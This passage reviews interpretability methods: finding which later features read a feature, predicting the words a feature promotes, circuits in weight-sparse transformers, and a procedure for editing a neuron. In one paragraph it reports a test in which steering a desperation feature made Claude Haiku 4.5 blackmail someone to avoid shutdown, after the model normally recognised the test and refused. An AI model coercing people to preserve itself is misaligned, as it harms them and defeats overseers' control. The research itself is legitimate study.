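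To find which later features read from a given feature, Goel and colleagues start with the virtual weights, which measure how well the feature's writing vector matches the later features' reading vectors. Many of these matches never matter because the two features are rarely active together. They therefore weight each connection by how the two features are active together in ordinary text, which gives a measure called TWERA, and list the strongest connections.

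They tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score was

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

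| What Claude saw about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus its main readers | 0.381 |
| Texts, promoted words and main readers | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the right feature's average rank would improve from 2.8 with texts alone to 2.4 with all the information. This gain is small, and ten groups are too few to estimate it precisely. The researchers also chose features whose standard descriptions were similar, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. On an ordinary set of candidates, the descriptions might do better and the readers might add less.

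Predictions are more useful for narrowing down a long list of candidates than for choosing among five, because an editor can steer with each of the five. Goel and colleagues used readers to narrow down features in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had readers that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Adding that feature made the model blackmail, and adding any of the others did not.

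Another way to find a feature's readers is to steer the feature and measure what changes. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers one feature at a time and records the five features whose activation rises most in each chosen layer. This method includes indirect effects through the layers in between, but the result may depend on how strongly the feature is steered.

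### Predicting which words a feature promotes

In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) test a related prediction about which words become more likely when one steers with a feature. Like the J-lens, their lens follows a small change through all later layers, but it uses the derivatives from one reference prompt instead of an average over many. A second version works backwards to the input and predicts which words activate the feature.

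They steered the model with each feature after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 words that rose most in the model's ranking. The table gives the share of these words that each method had listed in its own top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens | Query Lens's predicted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
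| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Including the later layers helped in every model, though the gain in the two larger ones was close to the margin of error. Even in GPT-2 Small, the best list contained only about four of the 25 words. The last column matters most to an editor because it shows that the words activating a feature are a very poor guide to the words it promotes.

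The strength of an intervention also affected the predictions, and no single strength was best for every model. As a comparison, Lee and colleagues set a feature to a fixed value on the reference prompt and listed the words whose logits rose most. Raising the value from 1 to 10 increased the share of correct words from 5.9 to 9.7 per cent in Gemma 3 270M but slightly reduced it in GPT-2 Small.

Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions. If so, an editor could choose a change that affects some later layers but not others. They fitted maps from features to the responses of later layers in GPT-2 Small, and found that maps to the same layer were more alike than maps to different layers. This evidence is indirect, because they compared the directions in which the layers respond, which may not be the directions they read.

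### Training models to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model that has to use small circuits, rather than look for such circuits in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that write Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, so researchers have few connections to follow.

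They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the model held at its average values, which means a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

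The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are outside the circuit. An edit to these parts could still have side effects, and the tests that cut the circuit measured only the damage to its own task.

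Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on a circuit for nested lists. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. It estimates the depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, as if it were flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The map predicted the effect of changing the prompt rather than the model, but few maps of ordinary models have passed such a clear test.

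Gao and colleagues used a sparse model to edit a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with a set of linear maps that translate between their activations. They then changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

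Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

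Small circuits may also look more faithful than they are, because replacing the removed parts with their averages is a mild change. The circuits did much worse in early tests that used values from random texts instead. Activation patching can also be misleading. If both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching between them doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

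*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Complete maps of large dense models are still a distant goal, so anyone who edits such a model today has to work with a partial map. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models fully but now puts more emphasis on research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

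### A procedure for editing a neuron

Suppose someone wants Llama 3.1 8B to stop promoting "John" for the password tool and is considering changing neuron 2760. The results above suggest the following steps.

1. Collect prompts that vary in wording, names and subject, and set some aside for the final test. Look for neurons that matter on single prompts as well as those that recur. In the name task, the recurring parts seemed to represent the template, and removing them left the answer unchanged.

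2. List what activates the neuron and which later parts read it. The two "green" features had similar triggers and promoted similar words, but different readers. An editor can find readers from the weights, counting only connections between parts that are active together, or by making a small push and recording which later neurons respond.

3. Record the neuron's activations on ordinary text and stay within that range. The lenses predict the effects of small changes, and the comparison with fixed feature values shows that the strength can alter the result. Neuron 2760 promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so the edit should move it towards zero and not to a large positive value.

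4. Repeat the edit with random neurons in the same layer, adding vectors of the same length to the stream. Removing the component circuits that RelP found did only slightly more damage than removing random components. Without that comparison, the circuits would have seemed much more important than they were.

5. Test the edit on the prompts set aside and on unrelated tasks. Removing one task's neurons from Gemma 2 2B cost other tasks more than a quarter of their accuracy. The list of readers suggests which tasks to include. Someone who suppressed the colour-code feature and asked only about grass would think the edit was harmless, although the model now gave the wrong code for green.
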